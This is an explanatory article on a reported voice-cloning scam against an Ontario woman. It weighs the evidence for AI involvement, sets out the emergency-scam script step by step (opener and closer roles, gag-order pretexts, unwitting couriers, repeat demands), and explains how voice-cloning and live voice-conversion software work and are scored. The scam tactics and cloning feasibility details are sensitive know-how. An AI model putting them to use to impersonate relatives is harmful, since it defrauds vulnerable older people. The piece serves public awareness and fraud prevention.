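# The Ontario woman who lost $12,250 to a suspected AI voice-cloning scam

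## The calls, the two withdrawals and what was reported

In an emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative or friend in urgent trouble, or as someone acting for them, and asks for money. The trouble is often a car crash or an arrest, and the money is often for bail. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, the national body that collects fraud reports, treats the "grandparent scam" as a variation in which an older person answers the phone, typically a landline, and hears from a supposed grandchild or someone speaking for the grandchild. Criminals ran this fraud for decades without special equipment. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, and Canadian police and journalists have begun to mention this software when they warn people about these calls.

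Angie McCaw of Smiths Falls, a town in eastern Ontario, lost $12,250 (Canadian) to an emergency scam at about the end of July 2026. The caller sounded to her like her brother. Foran (2026) reported her story on August 6 in *‘It sounded like my brother’* for CTV News, a Canadian television news service. Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from that short article, which is based mostly on McCaw's account. Other outlets have since described the case as an AI crime. It may well have been one, but no published evidence shows whether software produced the voice.

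### McCaw's account

The call came about a week before the article, on or around July 30. The caller said he was Mike, which is the name of McCaw's brother. "When I picked up the phone it sounded like someone I knew," she told CTV. When she asked what was wrong, he said he had been in an accident, had a broken nose, and was at fault because he had hit someone from behind. McCaw is close to her brother and wanted to help him immediately.

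Another person then came on the line, claimed to be a lawyer and said Mike needed bail money or he would spend the night in jail. McCaw withdrew $6,000 from the bank, and a courier came to her home to collect the cash.

Later somebody contacted her again with a new development: Mike was now facing a lawsuit, and she needed to send more money for his legal defence. She went into the bank a second time and took $6,250 from her line of credit, which is a standing loan that a customer can draw on up to a limit. The second payment was therefore borrowed money, and it was slightly the larger of the two. "Ultimately I made a mistake," she said of it. That cash went to the courier as well. (Headlines round the total down to $12,000.)

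McCaw still believed the story when she rang her brother to find out how he was doing and whether he was ready to stand trial. Mike had no idea what she was talking about. He told her that he had no lawyer, that there had been no accident, and that she had been scammed. McCaw said this was when she first realised that none of it was real, and she mentions no earlier doubt about the voice or the courier who came to her door. She was relieved that Mike was safe, then angry.

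Foran writes only that McCaw "was contacted again" before the second withdrawal, so it is unclear who contacted her, whether they did so by phone, and whether she heard "Mike" a second time. If the supposed lawyer handled the lawsuit story alone, she handed over more than half of the money without hearing what seemed to be her brother's voice again. It is also unclear how much time passed between the two withdrawals. She would have had hardly any chance to think in a single afternoon, but over several days she would have had time to ring Mike, and her not doing so would be harder to put down to panic.

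### The evidence for a copied voice

The caller could have used a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that software makes to sound like a particular person, or could have been a human impersonator posing as the relative in their own voice. An impersonator does not need to be a gifted mimic. In a warning about an Ontario victim who lost $5,500 on April 28, 2026, Kingston Police describe suspects who use generic terms such as "Grandma" or "Grandpa" and claim to have an illness. An illness or a broken nose would give the listener a reason to excuse a voice that sounds slightly off.

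McCaw says the man sounded like her brother. She knows Mike's voice well, so she is a good judge of the resemblance, but her impression can't rule out either a clone or a lucky impersonator. Her first description is also less specific than the headline. She said the voice "sounded like someone I knew", and the name Mike follows immediately. She may have recognised her brother before the caller named himself, or may equally have heard the resemblance because the caller had just said he was Mike. We can't tell which from a sentence she recalled a week later. None of her published remarks mention artificial intelligence.

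The claim about AI is the reporter's. Foran writes that the "new scam is believed to use AI voice cloning", but does not attribute this belief to anyone, such as a police officer, telephone company or audio analyst. The claim is also about a type of fraud rather than the call that McCaw answered. Calling the scam "new" is doubtful too, because seven weeks earlier Foran (2026), in *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam*, told a very similar story about a father and son and noted that this type of scam has been around for decades.

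CTV also labels its August story inconsistently. The headline refers only to a "fraudulent phone call", but the browser-tab title, "Ontario woman scammed out of $12,000 after AI scam call", makes a stronger claim about McCaw's call than the article supports. The caption on the accompanying video states as fact that fraudsters are using AI to make a voice on the phone sound like a relative's, but this is a claim about fraudsters in general.

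The only expert in the article is Jane Arnett of Check Point Software, which sells computer security products. Arnett said that criminals who get ten seconds of anyone's voice can recreate it "to sound exactly like the person". Foran says this comes from an interview "earlier this year". The June article has the same remark in almost the same words, so Arnett probably gave the interview before June 16, about six weeks before McCaw got the call. She was explaining what cloning tools can do in general and had not heard the call.

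The article contains a sister's impression, an unattributed belief about a category of crime, and an older comment about technology. None of these confirms the others, though placing them together under one headline makes it seem that they do. The Ontario Provincial Police have been more careful. In their warning, as it appears in NetNewsLedger's *OPP warn of fake family emergency scam demanding cash for bail*, they describe a sequence very close to McCaw's, with a collision, a "defence lawyer", a cash pickup and a second demand. About the voice, they say only that fraudsters can use cloning when they have access to audio samples.

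华侨网's *安省女子接到”亲弟弟”电话被骗$1.2万* (2026), a Chinese-language version for readers in Canada, came out the same day with pictures credited to CTV, but without some of the caution in the CTV text. It omits the word "believed", describes the voice as almost identical to Mike's, and adds in its full headline that AI voice-cloning fraud is rampant. It calls Mike a younger brother, perhaps only because the everyday Chinese words for "brother" specify older or younger and the writer had to pick one. It also says that Mike told his sister to call the police at once, a detail missing from the CTV article. Nothing in the piece suggests that its writer spoke to either of the McCaws, and the site's disclaimer says that the site has not verified the content.

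The case also appears in a public database of deepfake incidents, in an entry by Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation and detection software. The entry, titled *Reported AI Voice Cloning Scam Costs Ontario Woman Over $12K*, cites only CTV News and keeps the words "reported" and "allegedly". But its allegation is that this particular scammer used cloning to impersonate McCaw's brother, whereas the CTV sentence was about this type of scam. Anyone who tallies the database's entries will count McCaw's call as a cloning case on the basis of one hedged sentence by one reporter.

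### What has not come out

No recording of the call has surfaced, and there may never have been one. Without it, nobody can run the audio through detection software or play it to people who know Mike. There is also no description of how the line sounded, and no estimate of how long the supposed brother spoke before the supposed lawyer took over. The length matters because a long, responsive conversation would be harder to fake than a few seconds of distress, whether by software or by a human impersonator.

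The number that the call came from is missing too, along with whatever McCaw's phone displayed. The provincial police warn that scammers can spoof a phone number, making a call appear to come from a familiar contact. McCaw would have had a reason to believe the caller before he spoke if Mike's name came up on the screen, but would have relied more on the voice and the name if the number was unfamiliar.

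Foran does not explain how the callers knew that McCaw had a brother called Mike, or how they got her phone number and address. They may have asked her for the address when they arranged the courier. In the June case, the caller opened with "Do you know who this is?" and the father supplied his son's name, but McCaw says her caller gave the name first. That suggests research or leaked data, though the caller could also have guessed a common name. Foran also does not say where the callers could have found a sample of Mike's voice, such as a public video or a voicemail greeting. CTV published a photograph of Mike next to one of his sister but no interview with him, so his side of the story comes from her.

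The article advises readers to be wary of callers who want secrecy but does not mention whether McCaw's callers asked for it. They may have, since according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Emergency-grandparent scam* (2023), fraudsters tell victims that there is a gag order and that they cannot speak to anyone. Such an instruction would help explain why McCaw went to the bank twice before calling her brother.

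Foran does not mention whether McCaw reported the fraud, or to whom, and neither a police statement on the case nor a follow-up from CTV seems to have appeared since. Lanark Leeds Today, a local news outlet, has carried a warning from the local force, Smiths Falls Police, about a rise in grandparent scams in the area. An earlier report, CTV News' *Smiths Falls, Ont. couple loses $8,000 in 'grandparent scam'*, quotes one of the town's detectives. But no investigator has said in public how McCaw's callers worked or who they were. The courier could have been a member of the group or a driver who had no idea what was in the package. The father in the June case handed his $6,000 to an Uber driver.

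The bank is unnamed. Its staff could have asked McCaw what the cash was for at each of the two large withdrawals, the second of which was on credit. It is not known whether anyone asked, what she answered if they did, or whether she dealt with the same branch or teller both times. The article also leaves out whether she has recovered any of the money or asked the bank to forgive the $6,250 she borrowed.

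Most of these gaps are normal for a consumer story meant to warn people, but they limit what anyone can conclude about the part AI played. The familiar-sounding voice got McCaw to listen, and by her account she never questioned it. The caller also used her brother's name and described a plausible accident, and a second speaker soon took charge of the money. A stranger with a muffled voice and the name Mike might have collected the same $12,250 without any software. Or the likeness may have been the one thing that kept her from hanging up and calling her brother on the first day.

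## How the emergency scam script works

McCaw's callers used a story that crews have told to hundreds of other people. A crash, a relative in custody, a lawyer, cash and a courier recur in much the same order in American court records and Canadian police warnings. The IRS announcement *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026) summarises court records that describe a script callers have refined over time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* covers a separate case, in which prosecutors allege that managers of a call centre in the Dominican Republic gave employees scripts for posing as grandchildren.

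The target usually believes the caller is family before anyone mentions money, and each later step makes that belief harder to check.

### The distressed opening

The first caller sounds hurt or frightened and says something has just happened. The target starts dealing with the problem and probably pays less attention to the voice. McCaw first asked what was wrong. Distress also makes an imperfect imitation harder to notice, since few people know exactly how a brother or grandson sounds when he is crying or in pain.

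The made-up emergency is very often a car crash. A crash can happen to anybody, and by itself it explains why someone is hurt, why the police are involved, why someone is being blamed and why a lawyer is needed. If the scammers want more money later, they can also say that a stranger was injured in the crash.

The caller has to impersonate a specific person, and one way to do this is to let the target decide who it is. The caller opens with a family word such as "Grandma", or asks whether the target recognises the voice, and waits. When the worried target offers a name, as the father in CTV's June story did, the caller accepts it. The name then seems to confirm whose voice it is, even though it came from the target.

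The caller can instead learn the name beforehand. Crews do buy personal data, but it may not include the grandchild's name. Donoghue's *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant* describes a call sheet that police seized in Quebec and prosecutors later filed in a Vermont court. It listed the names, addresses, ages, phone numbers and estimated incomes of 34 people in Vermont, including a 78-year-old with an income of at least US$300,000. Police seized hundreds of these lists, and according to VTDigger, a Vermont news site, the call centres paid cents for each person's details. The published descriptions mention only facts about the person to be called. A caller with such a sheet knew whom to ring and roughly how much to ask for, but would still have needed to get the grandchild's name, most easily from the grandparent.

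Callers may also give an excuse for how they sound before the target can question it, as McCaw's caller did by saying he had a broken nose. After that, anything odd about the supposed brother's voice fits the story and may even make it more convincing. A cold or a bad line would work the same way.

### The handover to a "lawyer"

The Massachusetts prosecutors who brought the Dominican case call the two roles the "opener" and the "closer". The opener calls pretending to be a grandchild who has been in an accident. The closer then poses as the grandchild's lawyer and asks for the money. In the Dominican case the closer made a separate call, whereas McCaw's "lawyer" came on the line during the first call.

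Dividing the parts solves the hardest problem in the fraud. The target has listened to the relative for years, and every extra sentence is another chance to notice a wrong word or a missing memory. She has never heard the lawyer. Any fluent stranger can play him for as long as the job takes. The imitated voice therefore needs to last perhaps a minute, which is enough time to say who is calling, what happened and that somebody else will explain. (The minute is an estimate from how little the opener has to get across. The published case summaries don't give call lengths.)

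The lawyer also changes what the target is likely to ask. McCaw could have asked her supposed brother about things only Mike would know. With a lawyer, the natural questions are how much to send, by when and where, and most people have never arranged bail, so they can't recognise a wrong answer. If the target asks to speak to the relative again, the lawyer can say he is in a cell. Scammers can also reuse a convincing lawyer character. In the Vermont case, the "attorneys" sometimes gave several victims the same false names, according to the IRS.

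Some groups seem to run the scam without imitating a relative's voice. The Hamilton Police Service's *Project Sharp* describes a Montreal group whose callers posed as a police officer or lawyer and claimed to have a grandchild or other family member in custody. The police summary is brief, though, and some of the calls may have begun with someone posing as the grandchild. Between January 22 and April 8, 2024, the group took about $739,000 from 126 identified victims across Canada, most of them in Ontario. The average loss was nearly $5,900, close to McCaw's first payment of $6,000.

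### Secrecy, cash and the courier

One call to the real relative ends the fraud, as McCaw's call to Mike eventually did, so the supposed lawyer has to prevent it, usually with a fake "gag order". The prosecutor quoted by VTDigger wrote that the false attorney warns the victim that talking could make things worse for the family member. Callers in Saskatchewan also threatened punishment for anyone who told the police or mentioned the money, according to *Warning* (2025), a release from the province's branch of the RCMP, the national police. A grandmother who would normally call her daughter now believes that the call could hurt her grandson and that keeping quiet helps him.

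The caller may also give the victim a false story to tell the bank, so a teller who asks about the withdrawal may get a prepared answer. *Alleged grandparent scammers lived in luxury*, an article about Montreal scam networks, describes a woman called Madeline who withdrew thousands of dollars, practically all her savings. Following the caller's instructions, she told her bank that she wanted the money to invest in her son's new business.

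The scammers in these cases mostly wanted cash, which a bank can't recall and which carries no account name for investigators to follow. The pretext can vary while the payment method stays the same. Besides bail, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre lists lawyers', hospital and ambulance fees.

When a collector comes to the door, the target doesn't have to make a trip on which she might talk to a friend or walk past a police station. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) says the collector in that case posed as a bail bondsman, a person who posts bail for a fee in the United States. This gave the target an apparently official person to pay. The role is dangerous because the collector may be the only member of the crew whom the victim ever sees. Stefano Zanetti, a Canadian who led a scheme against elderly people in Pittsburgh and elsewhere, sent a three-man crew to the city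 in September 2021 and another in February 2022. Courts have convicted and imprisoned all six men, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced to More Than 15-and-a-Half Years in Prison* (2026).

Other crews pass this risk to strangers. In the Massachusetts case, a "runner" working for the crew would order a rideshare car to the victim's home. The driver picked up a package without knowing what was in it and delivered it to the runner nearby. Sometimes a driver also took the victim to the bank for more cash. The pattern was similar in Project Sharp, where Hamilton police say unsuspecting couriers made most of the collections. The driver a victim describes may therefore know nothing about the fraud, although the ride booking could still lead police to the person who ordered it.

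### The second demand

After a first payment, the scammers know that the target believes the story and can get hold of money. The target also has more reason not to doubt them, because admitting that the lawyer is fake now means admitting that the cash is gone. The scammers then need only a new reason to ask for more. McCaw's callers used a lawsuit. Those in the Massachusetts case claimed that there had been a "mix up", or that a pregnant woman in the crash had lost her baby, and they often went back to the same victim for more money, sometimes two or three times.

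Repeat victims can account for a large part of a crew's income. Fifteen of the 126 victims in Project Sharp paid more than once, and the Hamilton Police Service puts their losses at more than $243,000. If that sum is part of the $739,000 total, about an eighth of the victims lost a third of the money, an average of roughly $16,000 each, compared with about $4,500 for everyone else. McCaw, who paid twice, lost $12,250, which is closer to the average for repeat victims.

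### Bail in Canadian law

The scammer's story depends on the victim believing that cash gets people out of jail. In the RCMP's *Grandparent scam continues to target New Brunswickers* (2026), Constable Luc Picard says that nobody in Canada can be "bailed out of jail with any type of payment". This is good advice for anyone who gets such a call, because they should hang up, but it is not an accurate statement of the law.

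Section 515(2) of the Criminal Code lists the forms that a release order can take (Department of Justice Canada, 2023). The mildest form carries no financial obligation. Under the next, the accused promises to pay a set amount if they break a condition, and pays nothing upfront. The order may instead require one or more sureties, people who agree to supervise the accused and usually pledge their own money. Paragraph (d) allows an order that requires a deposit of money or other valuable security.

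The 200-kilometre rule that often appears in explanations of Canadian bail comes from paragraph (e). Under the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022), this paragraph lets a court require a deposit, with or without sureties, only if the accused ordinarily lives outside the province where they are in custody or more than 200 kilometres from the place of custody. The restriction therefore affects orders that combine a deposit with sureties, since paragraph (d) lets a court order a deposit without sureties even for someone who lives nearby.

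Courts are supposed to require cash bail only rarely. Under the ladder principle, a court has to consider release without financial terms first, and may move to something stricter only if the prosecutor shows that the milder form is inadequate. The leading judgment is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Antic* (2017), which concerned a man who was refused release because he did not meet the residence criteria in paragraph (e). According to Slaw, a Canadian legal website, the judgment means that courts should rely on cash bail only in exceptional circumstances, when release with sureties is unavailable. If the accused or a surety has assets that the court could recover, pledging them puts the same pressure on the accused as cash would.

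Parliament amended these rules shortly before McCaw's call. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bail and Sentencing Reform Act* (2026) describes the changes, which took effect on July 15. The ladder principle remains, but the Code now makes clear that it does not cover people under a "reverse onus", who must show why a court should release them. The offences that trigger a reverse onus include drug trafficking, violent extortion and certain firearms crimes. The department's list does not include being at fault for rear-ending another car, which is all that "Mike" confessed to.

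Under Ontario's new rules, anyone who owes a bail deposit must pay it within two business days after the accused's release, according to RRI Canada's *Tighter Rules for Bail Security Deposits and Surety Reporting* (2026). They can use cash, a money order or a bank draft made out to the Minister of Finance, and they normally pay the clerk of the Ontario Court of Justice at the location named in the release order. These rules may not have been in force when McCaw got the call. Where they apply, the accused is released before the deposit is paid, contrary to the threat that Mike would spend the night in jail.

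Ontario's older bail practice was closer to what the scammers described. Steps to Justice's *Do I have to deposit cash to get bail?*, a legal guide for the public, explains that an accused person from outside the province or from more than 200 kilometres away might have to deposit cash before leaving custody, and that a lawyer can deposit it for them. Since lawyers can handle bail money, it was not foolish of McCaw to find the request plausible.

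A Canadian court can make a cash deposit a condition of release, but should do so only when lighter terms are inadequate or unavailable, and the money goes to the court. Police can also take a deposit in some cases when they release someone themselves, and must pass it on to a justice. None of these provisions involves a courier collecting cash from a relative's home.

### How a crew divides the work

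The Vermont prosecution gives the most complete picture of how such a crew operates. The callers in that case worked in and around Montreal from the summer of 2021 until June 4, 2024. CP24's *More suspects from Montreal charged in massive grandparent scam in the US* (2026) places the call centres in Pointe-Claire and Vaudreuil-Dorion, west of downtown. When Canadian police raided several centres on the last day, they found many of the defendants on the phone with elderly people in Virginia.

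Managers had the phones ready each morning and controlled the lists of people to call. Someone kept payroll records. Openers and closers spoke to the victims. When police came in, Jimmy Ylimaki, a closer, had call lists on his desk, and prosecutors say he had been placing calls moments before. Dave Leblanc of Florida worked on the collection side, where he posed as a bondsman or directed others to pick up packages victims had mailed. The prosecutor said Leblanc and his immediate partners personally collected between US$2.5 million and US$3 million. The proceeds then went to Canada through cash deliveries, bank transactions and sometimes cryptocurrency.

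The Dominican call centre had a similar structure and kept a running scoreboard of how much money openers and closers had brought in. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (2026), the call centre's launderer gave the operators access to bank accounts in the names of purported businesses, and runners deposited the victims' cash in those accounts.

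This arrangement protects the people at the top, since a driver knows only an address and a closer may never meet the collector. It also means that a good mimic or good voice-cloning software would improve only one of the crew's jobs. The crew would still need people to argue about bail, fetch the money and move it abroad.

### The prosecutions

A federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians on February 20, 2025, over losses of more than US$21 million in more than 40 US states. Police in Canada arrested 23 of them on March 4. Global News' *RCMP arrest alleged ringleader of massive $21M grandparent scam* reports that police arrested Gareth West, the alleged ringleader, in St-Colomban, Quebec, on July 4. Ylimaki, one of the 25, had gone to Costa Rica and then to Nicaragua, apparently because Nicaragua has historically refused American removal requests, but Nicaragua removed him. In March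 2026 he became the first of the 25 to appear in a US court, where he pleaded not guilty. Donoghue wrote at the time that the others were still facing extradition from Canada. Lapierre (2026) reported on October 28, in *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty*, that Ylimaki had changed his plea to guilty.

Police arrested seven more Canadians in the case on May 7, 2026, under a separate indictment described in the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026). Prosecutors had earlier charged nine other people, including Leblanc, who received 37 months in prison in 2025. The remaining defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

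All six defendants in an earlier Kentucky prosecution have been sentenced, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Canadian Man is the Sixth and Final Defendant Sentenced* (2025). The case covered calls from August 2020 to May 2021 that cost hundreds of victims more than US$3 million. Of the two Canadians whom the court considered managers or supervisors, one received six years and the other five years and one month. A money launderer received six years. Two couriers who had travelled from Panama received six months and sixteen months, and a New Mexico man who sometimes collected cash and sometimes guarded it in a "safehouse" received eighteen months. Zanetti's sentence in Pittsburgh was far longer, at 188 months. The U.S. Department of Justice links his scheme to the same call centres as the Vermont indictment.

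American courts continue to sentence Canadians for this fraud. *Un Canadien est condamné aux États-Unis pour avoir fraudé des personnes âgées* (Noovo Info, October 2026) reported a 33-month sentence for a New Brunswick man.

A recent Canadian case led to lighter sentences. Ciprian Teodor and Alexandra Condurache, both from Quebec, were arrested in December 2025 after a series of calls about a grandson in a collision. Gray (2026) reports in *Man and woman from Quebec sentenced for roles in Saskatchewan grandparent scam* that Teodor was convicted of defrauding eleven people in Saskatchewan of more than $5,000 each. After credit for time served, he received 212 days in jail, three years of probation and an order to repay several victims. Joy (2026) reports in *Quebec man sentenced to jail for Regina grandparent scam* that Condurache received a sentence to be served in the community. The sums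 were far smaller than those in the American cases, so the gap in punishment is weak evidence of how the two countries would treat the same crime.

The announcements of the Vermont, Kentucky, Pittsburgh and Massachusetts charges and sentences do not mention AI or voice cloning. The Massachusetts announcement refers to "phone and computer technology" at the callers' desks, but only as equipment for calling victims. Announcements leave out most of an indictment, so the full charges may mention voice cloning or AI. But the prosecutors publicised scripts, scoreboards, false names and call lists, and they would probably have mentioned voice-copying software if investigators had found any.

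## How software copies a voice from a short recording

If McCaw heard a clone, somebody must first have had a recording of Mike. What software can get from a recording depends on which parts of the voice are in it. The vocal folds set the pitch. The throat, mouth and nose strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, which gives a voice its timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people speaking at the same pitch. The rest comes from habits, such as accent, pace, pauses and the way a sentence trails off. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the phonetician Francis Nolan in describing a voice as the product of physical constraints and the speaker's choices.

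Even a very short recording reveals a speaker's pitch and resonance, because every vowel carries both. At about 150 words a minute, three seconds of speech contain seven or eight words. Ten seconds contain about 25, enough to reveal much of the speaker's accent and something of their usual pace. But those words were all spoken in one mood and recorded on one microphone. Yang and colleagues reject the idea of a fixed "voiceprint", because the same person's speech varies with emotion, health, age, speaking style and recording equipment. Cloning software copies how someone sounded in one recording and fills in the rest from patterns in other people's speech.

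### Turning a sample into new speech

A text-to-speech cloner takes a voice sample and some text, and produces audio of the text in that voice. It starts by turning the sample into numbers.

Some systems use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. Developers train a neural network on recordings of many people until it produces similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. The list is the same length whether the recording lasts three seconds or thirty, so it keeps the general character of the voice but not how the person said any particular word.

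Other systems keep far more of the sample by converting it into audio tokens. A tokenizer cuts the recording into short frames and replaces each frame with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. The tokenizer in *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) produces 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with up to 32 tokens, each with 1,024 possible values. The first token describes the frame roughly, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. At 32 tokens per frame, a ten-second sample becomes 125 frames and 4,000 tokens.

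*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Alibaba that can copy a voice using both methods. The embedding suits real-time use. Giving the model the sample's audio and transcript better preserves prosody, the melody and timing of speech.

A model much like the ones behind chatbots then predicts audio tokens for the new words. Leaving out some training details, and writing the sample as a separate term, one of the two MOSS-TTS models works with this probability:

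$$p(\mathbf{A}\mid \mathbf{E},\mathbf{P})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{j=1}^{N_q}p\left(a_{j,t}\mid a_{<j,t},\;a_{:,<t},\;\mathbf{E},\;\mathbf{P}\right)$$

- $\mathbf{A}$ is the full set of audio tokens for the new speech.
- $\mathbf{E}$ is the text to be spoken.
- $\mathbf{P}$ is the sample (the "prompt"), as tokens.
- $T$ is the number of frames in the new speech, and $t$ is the current frame.
- $N_q$ is the number of tokens per frame, here 32, and $j$ is the position within the frame, from coarse to fine.
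- $a_{j,t}$ is the token the model is about to choose.
- $a_{<j,t}$ are the coarser tokens it has already chosen for this frame, and $a_{:,<t}$ are all the tokens in earlier frames.

The probability of the utterance is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text, the sample and the tokens before it. The model usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same sentence sounds slightly different each time.

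The model learns from its training data to match the voice in a sample. For each target clip, the MOSS-TTS developers cut crops of up to 30 seconds from the same speaker's other clips in the same recording, and kept the crop whose speaker embedding was closest to the target's. The model then had to predict the target clip from its text and that crop. After enough examples with different speakers, it can copy a new speaker's voice from a short sample without retraining, which researchers call zero-shot cloning. Because the target and the crop come from one recording, they usually share a mood and a microphone too, so the model probably also learns to copy the sample's tone.

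Finally, a decoder turns the tokens back into a waveform, the signal that a loudspeaker plays.

Several systems from 2026 generate speech without tokens. In *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, a report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that rounding speech to codebook entries permanently discards the fine texture of a voice. Their model instead predicts unrounded numbers, starting each short stretch of sound from random noise and refining it. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) explains a drawback of this approach. Without a codebook to round slightly wrong predictions back to valid sounds, small errors feed into the next step and build up, so developers need other ways to keep long passages stable.

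This technology was not new when McCaw received the call. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., January 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which treated cloning as token prediction and needed only a three-second sample. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech, compared with more than five million hours in ten languages for Qwen3-TTS. *VALL-E 2* (2024) presented VALL-E's successor as the first zero-shot system to reach human parity.

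### Cloning in a live conversation

On a phone call, a caller using text-to-speech software has to supply the text while the listener waits. The software adds little delay. Qwen3-TTS can produce its first sound in 97 milliseconds, and dots.tts in 54 to 85, depending on the mode. A person typing a reply takes several seconds. A chatbot could write one much faster, and dots.tts is designed to start speaking while the chatbot is still writing. A caller could also play clips made in advance, but this would work only as long as the listener asked predictable questions, such as McCaw's first, about what was wrong.

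Voice conversion avoids the problem because a person does the talking. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning et al., 2025) defines it as changing a speaker's timbre while preserving the words. The caller can answer any question as quickly as he can think, and his hesitations, his sobs, and much of his accent and rhythm can come through in the copied voice. A text-to-speech clone can imitate some of Mike's speech habits from a sample, while a converted voice has Mike's timbre but keeps more of the caller's habits.

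Conversion can't be instantaneous because the software has to collect some speech before changing it. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) collects 160 milliseconds at a time and takes about 52 more to process them, a total of roughly 212. Guo and colleagues report a total delay of 77 milliseconds. *Zero-VC* (2026) processes 20-millisecond frames without waiting for any later sound, while comparable designs wait for 40 to 60 milliseconds, though these figures exclude computing time. The phone network adds further delay, but a listener could easily blame an extra fifth of a second on a mobile connection.

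The software also has to keep up with the caller. *TVTSyn* (2026) reports delays of about 79 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 132 on an ordinary one, and describes both as comfortably within real-time bounds. By the paper's own numbers, though, the ordinary processor takes about 1.2 seconds to convert one second of speech, so the converted voice would fall further behind the longer the caller talked without a break. Other converters are fast enough to avoid this. MeanVC's full pipeline, for example, takes about a third of a second to convert one second of speech on a single processor core.

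Converters can also handle voices that were not in their training data. *X-VC* (2026) tested live conversion on a benchmark that researchers also use for text-to-speech cloners, and its system matched the target speaker's voice at least as closely as the other live converters did.

### How researchers score a clone

Developers mostly report two numbers. The word error rate measures whether the speech is intelligible. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and the researchers compare the transcript with the intended text:

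$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words replaced by a wrong word, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number wrongly added, and $N$ the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "I had an accident and broke my nose" and the recogniser transcribes "nose" as "toes", one of the eight words is wrong and the rate is 12.5%.

Speaker similarity measures whether the clone sounds like the right person, at least to a machine. Software computes one speaker embedding for the sample, $\mathbf{e}_1$, and another for the clone, $\mathbf{e}_2$, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

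$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_2\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, with (3, 4, 0) for the sample and (4, 3, 0) for the clone. The top is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Each list has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A different speaker with the embedding (0, 3, 4) would score 12/25, or 0.48, against the sample. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries.

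Most of the reports use a public benchmark called Seed-TTS. Its English part has 1,088 test sentences, according to *RSE-TTS* (2026). The table below gives English results compiled by Chen and colleagues. The row for real recordings comes from *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a newer Alibaba system.

| Speech | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
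| Real recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 |
| MiniMax-Speech (2025) | 1.65% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-TTS (January 2026) | 1.23% | 0.717 |
| MOSS-TTS (March 2026) | 1.92% | 0.693 |
| dots.tts (June 2026) | 1.30% | 0.771 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (July 2026) | 1.54% | 0.762 |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 (October 2026) | 1.27% | 0.739 |

All six systems had fewer word errors than real people, and three also scored higher on similarity. Both results can be misleading. Real speakers mumble, and the recogniser sometimes mishears them, whereas a synthetic voice can be unnaturally clear. Xiang and colleagues found that lowering the error rate consistently made the speech less natural and expressive. Perfect diction would be a flaw in a call from a man who is supposed to have a broken nose and be facing a night in jail.

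The similarity score for a clone compares it with the recording it was made from. The score for real recordings compares two separate recordings of one person, who may have been in a different mood or further from the microphone the second time. A clone that reproduces details like these from its sample can score higher than a real recording of the same person. Some systems, including JoyAI-Voice 2.0 and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, also went through a stage of training that rewarded high similarity and accurate transcription, so part of their scores may come from changes that affect the scoring software but that a listener wouldn't notice.

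Scores also depend on the scoring software. Xiang and colleagues used two embedding models and found that they often ranked the same systems in a different order. They also list MiniMax-Speech at 1.90% and 0.738, far from the figures in the table, so small gaps between systems deserve little weight. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) compared two models from the company ElevenLabs and found that the one that scored better on most automatic measures did worse with human raters.

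Producing clear speech seems to be easier than matching a voice. The main system in *RSE-TTS* has 118 million adjustable numbers, compared with about two billion in dots.tts, yet its word error rate is almost the same, at 1.33%. Its voice similarity score is only 0.552, though its developers process the recordings slightly differently before scoring.

### Are ten seconds enough?

Jane Arnett, CTV's expert, said that ten seconds of anyone's voice are enough to make a copy that sounds "exactly like the person". Current systems can produce a recognisable copy from less, as Qwen3-TTS accepts three seconds. But it is doubtful that a copy made from ten seconds would sound exactly like the person, or that ten seconds would be enough for every voice.

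*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the closest published test. Tang and Groh took interview and podcast recordings of 100 public figures, averaging 11.6 seconds, and made clones with a commercial text-to-speech system. Listeners heard a real recording of a person followed by a second clip, and said whether both came from the same speaker. They answered "same" 69% of the time when the second clip was another real recording of that person, 59% when it was a clone made from that other recording, and 26% when it was a real recording of a different person of the same sex, age bracket and accent group.

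A sample of about ten seconds took the clones roughly three-quarters of the way from a similar-sounding stranger to the real person. Some clones worked much better than others. For 26% of the 400 clone pairs, most listeners said the clone and the real recording were different people. Tang and Groh point out that a clone may pass for a human without sounding like the person it copies.

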